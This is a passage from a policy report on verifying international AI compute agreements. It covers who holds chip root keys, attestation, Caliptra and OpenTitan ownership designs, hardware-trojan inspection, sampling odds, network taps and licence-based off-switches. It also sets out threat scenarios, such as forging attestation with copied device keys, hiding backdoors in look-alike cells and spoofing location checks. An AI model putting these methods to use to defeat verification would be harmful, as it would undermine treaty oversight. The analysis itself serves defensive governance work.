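| Signing firmware | Put spyware or a shutdown command in B's chips | Install firmware that misreports what runs on the chip |
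| Publishing reference values | List doctored firmware as correct, or leave out firmware that B honestly runs | List its own doctored firmware as correct |
| Revoking certificates | Declare B's honest chips invalid | Keep a chip in good standing after someone has stolen its key |

Some of these abuses are much more dangerous in combination. Suppose A's firm signs firmware with a hidden channel for copying B's models. If the firm also publishes the reference values, it can list that firmware's hashes as correct, and the firmware would pass a check by B or by the neutral party, N. If N instead published the reference values after examining each release, the chips would still accept the doctored firmware, but their reports would contain a hash that is not on N's list. Even if N listed false hashes, it could not make a chip run anything.

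Reference values can also cause trouble when everyone is honest. NVIDIA repaired some chips of the H100's generation by permanently switching off faulty memory channels, which changed the hardware measurements in their reports. Older drivers did not recognise the change as valid, so genuine, working chips could fail attestation. NVIDIA published a notice that this was not a security problem and advised customers to cite it when explaining the failures to their security teams. That is reasonable advice for a customer who trusts NVIDIA, but if 40 chips in B's data centre failed this way, A might suspect tampering, and B would need A's firm to show that it had not tampered with them.

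Checking a chip also gives its maker information. NVIDIA says its attestation service collects IP addresses and the unique identities of chips. If B or N used that service to check B's 10,000 chips, A's firm would gradually get a list of which chips B had and where they were on the network. Keeping local copies of the reference values would reduce this leak, but a revocation check is much less useful if the answer is a month old.

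Three of the powers depend on what the checking computer accepts, so A and B could take them from the maker without altering a chip. They could keep their own lists of correct hashes and revoked chips, and put their own root certificate above the existing device keys. In NVIDIA's system, the root certificate used for checking is a file. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends reinstalling the company's software kit if that file is missing. The states would have to write their own checking software, though, and the maker may not help. NVIDIA (2026), for example, does not support anyone else's attestation certificates for the separate security chips that protect start-up in some of its equipment.

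The other two powers are harder to transfer. A chip accepts only firmware signed with a particular key, and its device key is set during manufacture, before B has had any chance to watch.

### How a secret gets into a chip

The maker can put a secret in the chip from outside, have the chip generate one, or derive one from tiny physical differences between chips. Who could have a copy depends on the method. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, which specifies an open design for a security block inside data-centre chips, allows the first two methods and a mixture of them.

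With injection, a secure machine at the factory picks a random number and writes it into the chip's fuses. Whoever controls that machine, or the equipment between it and the chip, can keep a copy. CHIPS Alliance also warns makers to consider whether someone could write the same secret into several devices. A's firm could deliver one chip to B and keep a second with the same secret in a laboratory at home, then use it to sign reports that appear to come from the chip in B's data centre.

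If the chip generates the number itself, no factory machine needs a copy of it. But the designer of the chip's random number generator may be able to predict the number, and it still has to be stored in the fuses, where someone with the right equipment might read it. Caliptra stores it there in encrypted form. The decryption key is built into the hardware and shared by a whole class of chips, so A's designers would presumably know it. A thief at the factory would need both the contents of the fuses and this key.

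The chip mixes its own random number with one that the factory supplies. The result is unpredictable as long as either number is, which is also why A and B can safely mix their random numbers in a ceremony. But the mixing happens inside the chip, where B cannot check that the chip used both.

The third method uses a physically unclonable function. When a memory chip powers up, for example, each cell tends to settle at either 0 or 1, and small manufacturing variations make the pattern different on every chip. The chip can derive its key from this pattern whenever it starts, so nobody chooses the key and the fuses contain no secret to read while the power is off. A few cells settle differently from one start to the next, so the chip also has to store error-correction data. Anyone who can read the pattern during factory tests can work out the key, and a designer could leave a hidden way to read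 it later.

Whichever method the maker uses, it must certify the right public key. In Caliptra, the chip produces a certificate request during manufacture, and the factory's equipment passes it to the certifying authority. CHIPS Alliance warns that someone along the way could substitute their own request, in which case the maker would unknowingly certify an attacker's key. If A's firm had its chips made in a third state, that state's intelligence service might make the substitution, and neither A nor B would know.

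B cannot tell from a certificate how the secret got into the chip or how many copies exist. A chain of valid signatures can lead to a key that several people have.

### Designs that give the owner a key

Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that Petrie and colleagues recommend two open designs, OpenTitan and Caliptra, for the guarantee processor in a flexHEG device. Both divide control of a chip between its maker and its owner, though for commercial reasons. A cloud company that buys a million chips does not want their maker to be able to change them without the company's consent.

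OpenTitan calls the two parties the silicon creator and the silicon owner. The owner has separate keys for signing the code that the chip runs, for unlocking the chip, and for endorsing the next owner. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* sets out how a chip changes hands. If A's firm created a chip and B wanted to pass it on to C, the steps would be:

1. B wipes its secrets from the chip and signs a command to unlock it. From then on, the chip's attestations say that it is unlocked and do not name an owner.
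2. C creates its own keys and sends the public ones to B.
3. B endorses C's keys with a signature. A's firm could also do this.
4. The chip checks the endorsement, stores C's keys and generates a new random secret, from which it derives a new identity for attestation.
5. The chip restarts with code that C has signed. If the signature is valid, the chip disables B's keys and locks itself to C.

A's firm can endorse a new owner but cannot unlock a chip that B has locked, so it cannot use this procedure to take the chip from B. The weak point is the start-up code that enforces the procedure. A's firm, as the chip's creator, signs that code and could presumably sign a version that ignored the lock. B would be safe only while it controlled what was loaded onto the chip and could recognise the bad version.

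However, the keys for checking that start-up code need not belong to the creator. In OpenTitan's Earl Grey chip, the factory writes them into one-time programmable memory, and OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* describes how the maker can give different product versions different keys. An owner can therefore manage the keys for its own version. A committee of A, B and N might order a version containing the committee's public keys.

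The factory locks that memory, so the committee could revoke a key later but not add one, and it would have to choose its spare keys before production. The design also supports pairing an ordinary ECDSA signature with a hash-based one, SLH-DSA, to protect against quantum computers. Hash-based signing is the hardest kind to split among several holders, so the committee might have to keep that key whole in a single HSM.

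Caliptra divides a chip's identity into layers. The bottom layer is a permanent identity. The chip derives it from a secret fused into the hardware, and the maker certifies it. For the next layer, the chip combines the fused secret with random numbers that the owner burns into two spare slots after delivery. The layers above also mix in firmware hashes, so they change whenever the firmware does. Each layer's key signs a certificate for the next layer.

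CHIPS Alliance designed the owner's layer for a buyer who suspects that someone copied the fused secret before the chip arrived. The thief cannot derive that layer's key without the owner's random numbers. Between treaty rivals, this comes close to joint custody of a device key. A's firm may know the fused secret and B may know the random numbers it burned in, but only the chip holds both, so neither side can compute the key alone.

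This works only if A and B register the right key at the start. Someone who has copied the fused secret can use the permanent identity to issue a genuine-looking certificate for a false key in the owner's layer. CHIPS Alliance therefore requires the owner to have some other evidence that the new key comes from the chip. Inspectors from both sides could stand at the machine while B burned in its numbers, connect to it directly and record the new public key. The computers they use to check the chip should then accept only the registered key, even if the permanent identity has been used to certify another. Caliptra has no general revocation service for the owner's layer, so the two states would have to keep their own list of accepted chips anyway.

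Caliptra also requires two signatures on its own firmware, one from the maker and one from the owner, so A's firm and B could each veto the other's updates. But the chip takes the owner's public key from the firmware package itself unless the key's hash is in the chip's fuses. Without that hash, someone could install a package with a different owner key, and B would find out only by reading the chip's next attestation. The veto would also let B refuse to install a repair that A considered urgent.

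Neither state has to rely on certificates issued under the maker's root. CHIPS Alliance lets an owner's certificate authority certify the permanent identity or a layer above it. The Open Compute Project, an industry group where Caliptra began, uses the term "PKI owner" for any body that issues device certificates under its own root. The same key on a chip could have one certificate from A's firm and another from a treaty body.

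Open designs like these let B's engineers read how the chip is supposed to protect its keys, which they cannot do with most of the H100. But the CHIPS Alliance specification does not cover the physical layout, the factory's security or testing after manufacture, so B would have to check by other means that the factory built the chip as designed.

### When the host has a device key

In 2025, researchers extracted attestation keys from commercial processors to which they had physical access. Gu and colleagues note that the threat model for NVIDIA's system excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe the circuits. A hospital may be able to accept this risk, because a cloud company has little to gain from taking its own chips apart to read patient records. But B would have 10,000 chips in its own building, several years to work on them, and spares to practise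 on.

With the device key from one chip, B can have another computer answer A's challenges with the right hashes. The certificates are genuine because the factory issued them honestly, and the revocation server has no record of a problem because nobody has reported a theft. This works whether A's firm, a committee of five or the United Nations holds the root key, because the root key only establishes that the device key is genuine, which it is.

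How much B can hide with one key depends on whether A keeps track of individual chips. If A only checks that each report comes from some genuine chip, B could use a single key to forge reports for the whole data centre. NVIDIA's list of results includes a unique identifier for each device, so A can insist on 10,000 different identifiers. B would then need one key for each AI chip whose report it wanted to forge.

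A CPU key may be more useful to B than an AI chip key, because the CPU's report is the one that covers the AI program. The server that Gu and colleagues tested had eight H100s. At that ratio, B's 10,000 chips would need 1,250 servers, and B could misstate the program running on 800 AI chips with the CPU keys from 100 servers. The AI chips' firmware reports could all remain accurate.

Whether A can repair the damage depends on which key B has taken. An H100 derives its attestation key partly from its firmware, so a firmware update can give the chip a new key and make a stolen copy of the old one useless for new reports. The device key and the secret in the fuses stay the same for the life of the chip. If B has either of those, A must stop accepting the chip and ask for a replacement. But A must first discover the theft, and B's forged reports will look exactly like genuine ones.

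## What a valid signature does not prove about a chip

A signed report can be false even if nobody has stolen a key. Suppose that A, B and the neutral party N hold the root key together, and a chip in B's data centre reports that it is running the agreed software. To get from the signature to the truth of the report, A needs an argument with four premises:

1. The signature is valid, and the certificates behind it lead to the agreed root key.
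2. Only this chip has the private key that made the signature.
3. The chip measures its software correctly.
4. The chip's design has no hidden function that could falsify the report.
5. Therefore the report is true.

| Premise | What joint custody of the root key contributes | How the premise can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| The signature is valid | Neither rival can certify an invented chip alone | A quorum certifies one |
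| Only this chip has the key | The committee can refuse to certify a key unless its staff saw the key come from the chip | Someone copies the private key at the factory or in B's building |
| The chip measures correctly | Nothing | B changes the circuits, or a flaw lets B's software deceive them |
| The design has no hidden function | Nothing | The designer included one |

Joint custody of the firmware-signing key would help with the measurements, though not against altered circuits.

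Suppose A's experts give the four premises, in the order above, a 95, 95, 90 and 80 per cent chance of holding, and treat them as independent. The chance that all four hold is then 65 per cent. If perfect custody raised the first figure to 100 per cent, that chance would rise only to 68 per cent. These figures are invented, but whatever the real ones are, no custody arrangement can make A more confident in the report than it is in the chip. If a premise fails, the report may still be true because B may be honest, but A is then relying on B's honesty and has gained little from attestation.

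The measurements have a weak point even in a chip that nobody has rewired. A chip starts by running a small piece of code, and each piece hashes the next before running it. No earlier code hashes the first piece, so it has to measure itself. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and four co-authors compare this to malware that hides its own traces. They suggest taking some chips apart to read the memory that holds the first piece.

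An attestation also describes only one moment. B could load the agreed firmware, answer A's challenge, and then restart the chip with different firmware. A could send challenges at random times and insist on quick answers, but a data centre isolated for security might not be able to reply quickly. Baker and colleagues list other options, including a hardware counter that records every clock cycle the chip runs without approved firmware, and an electricity meter outside the chip to show that the chip has been running continuously.

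Honest firms make mistakes too. According to Intel, researchers in 2024 found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and hardware roots of trust.

### When the designer is a rival

A's inspectors can assume that A's firm has not tried to deceive them. But when B's inspectors visit A's data centres under a reciprocal treaty, they have to assume that the chips' designer and the companies running the chips are working together to deceive B. Researchers more often assume an honest designer and a dishonest factory, and many of the security experts Baker and colleagues interviewed said the treaty case differed from the threats they usually consider.

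| What the designer controls | How A's firm could deceive B | Remedy from Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Key generation | Keep copies of device keys | Revoke stolen keys, so that a theft does no permanent damage |
| Firmware signing | Sign an update that falsifies measurements | Revoke the designer's key and give the inspector the power to approve firmware |
| Reference values | List the hashes of doctored firmware as correct | Host and inspector emulate a correct start-up together and record the hashes |
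| Performance figures | Understate the chip's speed | Compare the chip with known ones, or count its operations per clock cycle from images of its circuits and measure the clock from outside |

Revoking copied keys is the weakest of the remedies, because B can request it only after discovering the copy, and A's firm is unlikely to report itself. B would be safer with a device key that depends on random numbers A's firm never had, as in Caliptra's owner layer.

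Giving the inspector, B, control of the firmware would solve B's problem but create the same one for A, since B could then reprogram the chips in A's data centres. A jointly held firmware-signing key would suit both better. Either way, the chip has to stop accepting the old key, and it relies on circuits and code that A's firm designed to do so. B can run a functional test to check that the chip rejects a few updates signed with the old key, but this would not reveal a hidden exception.

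The joint emulation would run on a computer that protects A's private code from B's inspectors. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that such protection is secure only on equipment the inspector already trusts for other reasons. The two states would therefore need at least one mutually trusted computer, though N could house it and both states could guard it.

False performance figures matter because an inspector may try to account for all of a data centre's computing. Suppose A's declared jobs would fully occupy 10,000 chips at their stated speed. If each chip is 25 per cent faster than stated, A has the equivalent of 2,500 extra chips for undeclared work. A comparison with known chips would probably reveal a gap that large, but might miss one of 3 per cent.

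Even if all these remedies worked, B would still have to establish that the chip matches the design A's firm disclosed and that this design has no back door.

### Taking a chip apart

The semiconductor industry already takes chips apart to find the causes of failures and to settle patent disputes. An inspector would do it in four steps:

1. Engineers strip off the chip's layers one at a time and image each with a scanning electron microscope.
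2. They compare the images with the layout that the designer disclosed.
3. They work back from the layout to the netlist, the list of connections, and compare it with the disclosed one.
4. They search the netlist for functions that should not be there.

Instead of working backwards, they could rerun the designer's software and see whether it produces the same layout. But it may give a different result each time, and running it for a modern chip can occupy between 20,000 and 100,000 processor cores.

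Even comparing the images with the layout can miss changes. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2022) tested this method on four chips from successive manufacturing generations, labelled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. They had exchanged a few standard cells, the ready-made building blocks of a circuit, in each design. They found every exchange in the three older generations but missed some in the newest. Steffen Becker, one of the team, thought machine learning could probably find the rest (Ruhr University Bochum, *Detecting manipulations in microchips*).

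In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same images with a new method that detected every exchange. But they also found pairs of cells that do different things and look the same, or almost the same, from the back of the chip. Most of these pairs are logical opposites. For example, a buffer passes on a 1 as a 1, while an inverter turns it into a 0. Such pairs existed in all four generations and were most common in the smallest. The team swapped such cells in a small open-source processor to build a back door that gives a program powers it should not have, and an inspector with images like these could not see the change.

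Better microscopes would not necessarily help, because the resemblance lies mainly in the cells themselves. Imaging that shows how the manufacturer chemically treated the silicon could distinguish some pairs of cells, but *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST*, a 2015 paper, cites an estimate that imaging the required layer costs 16 times as much as imaging a layer of metal wiring. Designers can also avoid the confusable cells, which Dorschel and colleagues expect to have little effect on area or speed. However, they assume an honest designer whose chip someone alters on the way to production. A dishonest designer could choose confusable cells on purpose.

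Inspectors would rather examine a chip without destroying it. X-rays make this possible in principle, but the available methods either need a synchrotron (a type of particle accelerator) or show too little detail. In *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*, Levine, Alpert and colleagues (2023) reconstructed part of a 130-nanometre chip without cutting that part out, after adding a layer of platinum to the chip to generate the X-rays. Current AI chips have far finer circuits than the chip they imaged.

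Baker and colleagues are hopeful about the destructive method. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so they would save time by stripping many copies, each to a different layer, and imaging them all at once. Inspectors could also examine only the most important parts, such as the security module. Baker and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000, so 100 copies would cost $3 million, which two governments could easily afford. But the resulting picture would combine layers from 100 different chips. It would show a feature that every chip has, while an alteration in layer 40 of a single chip would appear only if that chip was the one stripped to layer 40.

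Harack, Trager and colleagues are much less hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford. They know of no way to image a leading chip without making it unusable, and they are unsure whether even the destructive method can map a whole chip. They also know of no way to prove that two chips are identical, so a state that tested dozens and found nothing would have no guarantee about the others.

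The two groups also disagree about secrecy. Harack and colleagues expect chip firms and their governments to resist any inspection that exposes trade secrets. Baker and colleagues reply that inspection may require less disclosure than it first appears to, and that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading chip designs. The reported thefts would probably not persuade a firm still trying to protect the rest of its designs to accept inspection.

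There is less disagreement about the physical limits. Baker and colleagues do not claim that a chip can still be used after it has been taken apart, and they class taking chips apart among their more ambitious options. They think that a random sample that shows no tampering would be good evidence about the remaining chips. Harack and colleagues accept that it can be, if a cheat would have to alter a lot of hardware.

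### One altered chip or a thousand

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third part of the flexHEG series, propose extensive tests on a random sample of finished devices, perhaps 1 in 1,000. If each device has a chance *p* of selection and a cheat has altered *n* of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered device is

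1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Sampling 1 in 1,000 devices gives a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of catching at least one of 1,000 altered devices. (Aarne and Petrie's footnote mistakenly describes this formula as the chance of missing them all.) If only 10 devices are altered, the chance of catching one falls to 1 per cent.

| Altered devices | Chance of catching one, testing 1 in 1,000 | Chance of catching one, testing 1 in 100 |
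|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 10 | 1 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 100 | 10 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 300 | 26 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 1,000 | 63 per cent | over 99.9 per cent |

To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of 10 altered devices, an inspector would have to test about 26 per cent of the total. For 10,000 AI chips at $30,000 each, the tests would destroy $78 million worth of chips. The inspector of warhead equipment could take apart four copies out of ten, but nobody would destroy that share of the chips in a data centre.

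As with the warhead equipment, sampling helps only against tampering with individual devices, and only if the test can detect it. If the test misses half of the altered devices, the chance of finding tampering in the batch of 1,000 falls from 63 to 39 per cent.

The number of chips a state must alter to cheat depends on its goal. Training a large model in secret takes many chips, so a state that alters them to do this runs a real risk of being caught by sampling. Aarne and Petrie think a few altered chips would be enough to break rules on fine-tuning or using a model, though only on a small scale. One might be enough to steal a powerful model. Harack and colleagues give the example of a single altered device in a group of chips that exchange unencrypted data, which could let an outsider read all of that data.

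Sampling is therefore more useful to an inspector looking for forbidden training than to a host afraid of spies. In the original example, A can tolerate a few bad chips among B's 10,000 because they could not do much training, but B cannot tolerate any if its most valuable models run on them.

Aarne and Petrie propose assigning finished devices to customers at random, which gives B some protection as long as A cannot influence the assignment. Suppose A's firm makes a million chips and 10,000 of them go to B. A single altered chip has only a 1 per cent chance of reaching B. To have a 95 per cent chance that at least one gets there, A would have to alter about 300 chips rather than just one. Testing 1 in 1,000 chips would have a 26 per cent chance of catching at least one of them, and other customers might also find some. Random assignment does not protect against alterations after delivery,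 for which Aarne and Petrie propose a register of devices, cameras and random on-site inspections.

### Watching the factory

Inspectors would have less to look for in finished chips if they had watched the production. Aarne and Petrie's proposals mainly concern the guarantee processor, the small chip that monitors an AI chip in a flexHEG device. They suggest locking the factory's equipment to the agreed design, so that producing anything else would require authorisation from an international body. Each major bloc would have a representative on site at all times. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every chip, and each production line's output would go to a randomly chosen test centre. The chips would travel in tamper-evident packaging, and the organisers would regularly invite outsiders, including intelligence agencies, to try to defeat the system.

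An attacker would have to subvert several machines without the observers noticing, route the altered chips to a corrupt test centre, and hope that none were sampled for detailed imaging. Aarne and Petrie think this would be extremely difficult even for a small number of chips, and that an attacker would probably look for an easier method.

This is convincing for a new factory that makes one simple product, but less so for the factories that make leading AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC dominates that business, and its production methods are among the secrets that Harack and colleagues expect governments to protect. Observers could also correctly certify that the factory had faithfully copied a design with a back door in it. Aarne and Petrie propose that rival states design the sensitive components together and that each side justify every choice, so that a choice with no good technical reason would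 stand out. If the blocs cannot cooperate on that, each could supply its own processor built to the same specification, and the device would lock whenever the two processors gave different outputs.

### Checking a simpler device instead

Imaging is reliable for a chip with a single layer and much larger features. Such a chip would be far too slow to train a modern AI model, and Harack and colleagues expect the loss of speed to be greatest in AI chips and the hardware that connects them. According to them, rivals can either produce the advanced chips cooperatively or arrange the verification so that nobody has to trust an advanced chip.

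The second approach would leave A's chips in B's data centre unchanged and rely on separate monitoring devices. Some would be power or temperature sensors, and others would be network taps, which copy data as it passes between machines. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides examine the devices' design, which should be open, as simple as possible and the same for everyone. The host could scan each device, take a random sample apart and limit how much data they send out. The inspector could buy the parts from suppliers it trusts and seal the devices in enclosures that reveal tampering.

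If A and B combined the proposals from the two reports, a network tap might work as follows:

1. The tap copies a random sample of the data that passes between two servers. B keeps the copy, and A receives only its hash.
2. Later, A picks some of the copies for a closer look.
3. B loads them into a small computing cluster that A supplied and operates. B guards the building and controls what leaves it.
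4. The cluster checks the copies against the hashes, so B cannot have changed them. It then reruns parts of the declared program to see whether they would have produced this data.

A would no longer have to rely on what the AI chips report about themselves. If B had rewired 300 chips to report clean software while they ran a forbidden job, the job's data would still pass through the taps. A would have to verify that the taps have no hidden functions, but this is much easier for a small device with one task.

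The taps have their own weaknesses. Data between servers can flow at around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so a tap can keep only a small part of it. The chips inside one server exchange data even faster, and tapping their proprietary connections would require redesigning them. If the chips encrypt their traffic, as they may for confidential computing, B has to disclose the keys to the cluster or turn the encryption off. Nobody yet has a complete method for proving from the copied data that the machines ran the declared program and nothing else. Baker and colleagues conclude that monitoring from outside suits agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing.

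Engineers are still working out how much the two sides would have to trust the monitoring device itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that uses taps to capture a cluster's traffic for later checks. As its title indicates, the paper aims to do this without any processor that both sides have to trust.

If a tap signs what it records, A again has to ask who else has the key and who certified it. But nobody has built these taps in quantity yet, so A and B could create the taps' root key in a joint ceremony before the first one leaves the factory.

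## Who should hold the root keys for AI chips

The maker of an AI chip already holds its root key, unlike with network taps, which nobody has built yet. The two states would therefore have to replace the maker's key or add others. The candidates for holding a root key are A's firm, A's government, the host state B, an international body, A and B jointly through a threshold key, and A and B separately, each with its own key.

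Published proposals focus more on who should approve licences and firmware than on who should certify device keys. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes chips that stop without fresh licences but treats the choice of authoriser as out of scope, though a footnote suggests domestic regulators or the members of an international agreement. Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, a talk on secure AI hardware, would let control begin with one government or a few and become multilateral later, without new chips. Aarne and Petrie would build the approvers' public keys into each device and expect the approvers to be major states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for on-chip verification features. It suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action where such a feature also serves as an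 enforcement tool.

All these suggestions concern keys that control what a chip may do. The comparison of root-holders below is this report's own inference from how the keys work.

### Keys that verify and keys that disable

If a root key only certifies devices, A can misuse it to fake a chip that reports a violation, or refuse to certify B's replacements. B's data centre keeps running, and B can invite the neutral party, N, to look for the fake chip and can ask again for the missing certificates. If A misuses a key that controls an off-switch, 10,000 chips stop, and B cannot restart them by disputing the shutdown.

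Certificate requirements are also easier to change. The owner of the computer that checks the certificates sets which signatures it requires, and can add or drop a signer later. The rule for an off-switch is built into the chip, so both states must accept whatever its designers chose.

Petrie's design would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, through each AI chip. Each block performs some simple but essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data, and controls it as follows:

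1. When the chip powers on, the block has a usage allowance of zero.
2. The block generates a fresh random number, which the chip's owner passes to the authoriser.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuits. If the signature is valid, the block raises its allowance.
5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

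Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would occupy about 0.5 per cent of an H100. To unlock the chip, an owner would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the surrounding circuits.

With attestation, every chip in B's building contains a device key worth stealing. In the main version of the off-switch design, the chips store no secret, so B could not extract anything from them that would help it make a licence. The danger moves to the authoriser's licence key. Petrie warns that an attacker who destroyed every copy of that key would disable the chips for good, and that a thief could issue unlimited licences. He recommends backups in several places to protect against destruction and a quorum of independent parties to protect against theft. He would also use different keys for different batches of chips, to limit the damage from any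 one theft.

A quorum is harder to run for licences than for a root key because the key that signs licences is in constant use. One of Petrie's calculations assumes 1,000 blocks per chip and two licences per block per day. For B's 10,000 chips, that makes 20 million signatures a day, or about 230 a second. No official could review them, so each share-holder would have to leave its share in a machine that signs automatically. The main design also uses ECDSA, a relative of DSS whose keys are awkward to split for the same reason as DSS keys. A and B could avoid splitting a key by making half the blocks accept only A's licences and the other half only B's.

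With that arrangement, either state could stop the data centre by not signing new licences. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to allow time to restore a broken connection or carry in new licences on a storage device. If A refused to sign, B would have only those few days of warning before the data centre stopped.

Dalrymple (davidad) sets requirements that would make this power less frightening to share. The owner must be able to trust that the device will not help anyone read or alter the owner's data, regardless of later firmware updates. Governments may limit which computations run, but only through policies they have disclosed. An update can permanently restrict what future updates may do. If chips met these requirements, A could not use its part of the firmware key to copy B's models. The two states could also permanently rule out some policies, such as one that would stop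 the programs a hospital already runs.

But a promise that survives every firmware update has to rest on something an update cannot change. That is presumably the silicon, and A's firm designed the silicon in B's chips. Dalrymple himself said that not all the engineering problems were completely solved. He also wants policies that can change as often as every ten minutes, so that governments can respond to a catastrophe. Two rival governments could hardly approve a new policy that fast, so someone would need standing authority to act alone in an emergency. A and B would also have to choose who holds that authority.

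### Six holders compared

If the root key only certifies devices, and A and B handle firmware separately with a stricter quorum, none of the six holders could use that key to disable a chip.

| Holder of the root | Can it forge? | Can it block? | Would a third state believe the evidence? | What happens if relations break down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's firm | Yes, it can invent chips that report violations | Yes | Only if it trusts the firm and A | A can order the firm to use the key against B |
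| A's government | Yes, in the same way | Yes | Only if it trusts A | A can use the key against B directly |
| B | Yes, it can invent chips that report compliance | Yes | Only if it trusts B | A has no evidence it can use |
| An international body | Yes, in either direction | Yes | Probably | The system works for as long as neither rival can paralyse the body |
| A and B, with a threshold key that needs both | Only together | Either can | Yes, unless it suspects collusion | Old certificates stay valid, but nobody can issue new ones |
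| A and B, with a root each | Only together | Either can, and can also withdraw an endorsement | Yes, unless it suspects collusion | Endorsements stay valid until one state withdraws its own |

All six arrangements would work on existing chips, because the checking computer decides which root to accept. The firm's root is already in place, and the other five arrangements require new checking software and new certificates for the existing device keys. The table covers only forgeries that use the root, because a forger could use a copied device key under any of the six arrangements.

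### A's firm or A's government

A's firm knows which chips it made, and its system already works. The firm also has customers in many countries, who would have good reason to leave if they caught it certifying a chip that didn't exist. That is probably enough to reassure a cloud customer.

A's government can give the firm orders, possibly secret ones, and NVIDIA's recent announcements would not reassure a government worried about this. When NVIDIA made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds, it also promised physical inspections of delivered chips and more cooperation with American national security authorities, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, adds that NVIDIA is creating a team for national security and global intelligence.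 A rival of the United States therefore has little reason to count the company and Washington as two independent key-holders, though none of this suggests that NVIDIA would forge anything.

The firm could answer part of the objection by publishing every certificate in a log that nobody can secretly edit. B would then see the certificate for an invented chip as soon as the firm published it, and could protest before any fake reports from that chip appeared. Outsiders would still have to decide whether the chip was invented or B had hidden a real one.

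China's complaints about the H20 are the nearest thing to a real test of letting the chipmaker hold the keys. TRT World reported that the Chinese regulator summoned NVIDIA in July 2025, citing the country's Cybersecurity Law, and demanded an explanation and supporting documents. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account thought to have close links to the state broadcaster CCTV, then alleged that back doors in the hardware could allow remote shutdown, and advised consumers to avoid the chip. *Nvidia phản bác cáo buộc bảo mật từ Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese report from Điện tử Ứng dụng, quotes an NVIDIA spokesperson denying that the company's chips had any back door.

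In early 2026 China also restricted imports of the H200, a more powerful chip. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) lists security as only one of the motives experts suggested, along with support for Chinese chipmakers and bargaining over trade. A government may therefore complain about back doors without fearing them much. The reported dispute was about what the chips could do, and the reports mention no proposal from either side to change who holds the keys. Joint custody of the firmware-signing key would have addressed only those capabilities that a firmware update could add.

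If A's government held the root key, the key-holder would at least be a party to the treaty and answerable under it. This might be enough for a strictly bilateral agreement, since A would not have to convince outsiders.

B, however, would be giving A the means to fabricate evidence against it. The treaty could require A to let N visit the accused chip before A makes an accusation public. A visit would expose an invented chip, but it would be less effective against a false report that a real chip was used in forbidden training last month, because such training might leave no trace for N to find.

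### The Chip Security Act

American legislation would increase the government's use of the maker's keys. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, aims to stop exported chips from being smuggled to countries such as China. Chipmakers would have to track the location of advanced AI processors and notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report in The Standard. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in 2026, and the Commerce Department would also have to study further safeguards under it, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

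The bill is close to becoming law. By November the Senate had added it to its version of the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on chip exports. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported then that the Trump administration had engaged with lawmakers on the three measures without endorsing them. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include them in the final text. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

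As introduced, the bill did not say how makers should track their chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a popular method in which a trusted server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, and the chip answers with proof of its identity. The delay shows the maximum distance between the chip and the server. If the answer takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because light travels about 3,000 kilometres in that time and the signal has to go both ways.

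This works only if nobody has copied the device key. A smuggler with a copy could take the chip anywhere and leave an ordinary computer in Malaysia to answer the server. The method depends on how well the maker protects its keys, but neither Eastland nor Reuters describes a provision in the bill on who should hold them. If the bill passes without one, the keys will presumably stay with the makers, and B's government would see the American state relying more on the makers' keys.

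### The host state

B could argue that it should hold the root key because it has the most to lose. The chips are in its building and run its models. If B held the root key, no foreigner could use refusals to harass it, and B would probably accept this arrangement at once.

B's certificates are also nearly useless to A as proof of compliance, because B could certify chips that don't exist. A's inspectors could count the real chips and compare the total with the sales records of A's firm, but then B's certificates would add very little.

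B's signature is worth having alongside another party's because it serves as a declaration. Once B has signed a certificate for chip 4,217, it cannot later deny having declared that chip, and a third state can hold B to that declaration.

### An international body

A third state would find the evidence easiest to believe if neither rival held the root keys. The IAEA already controls the keys for much of its own monitoring equipment, and the test-ban network has a central authority that certifies the keys of stations on many states' territory. An international body could also serve a treaty with 30 members, whereas A and B would find it awkward to certify every other member's chips.

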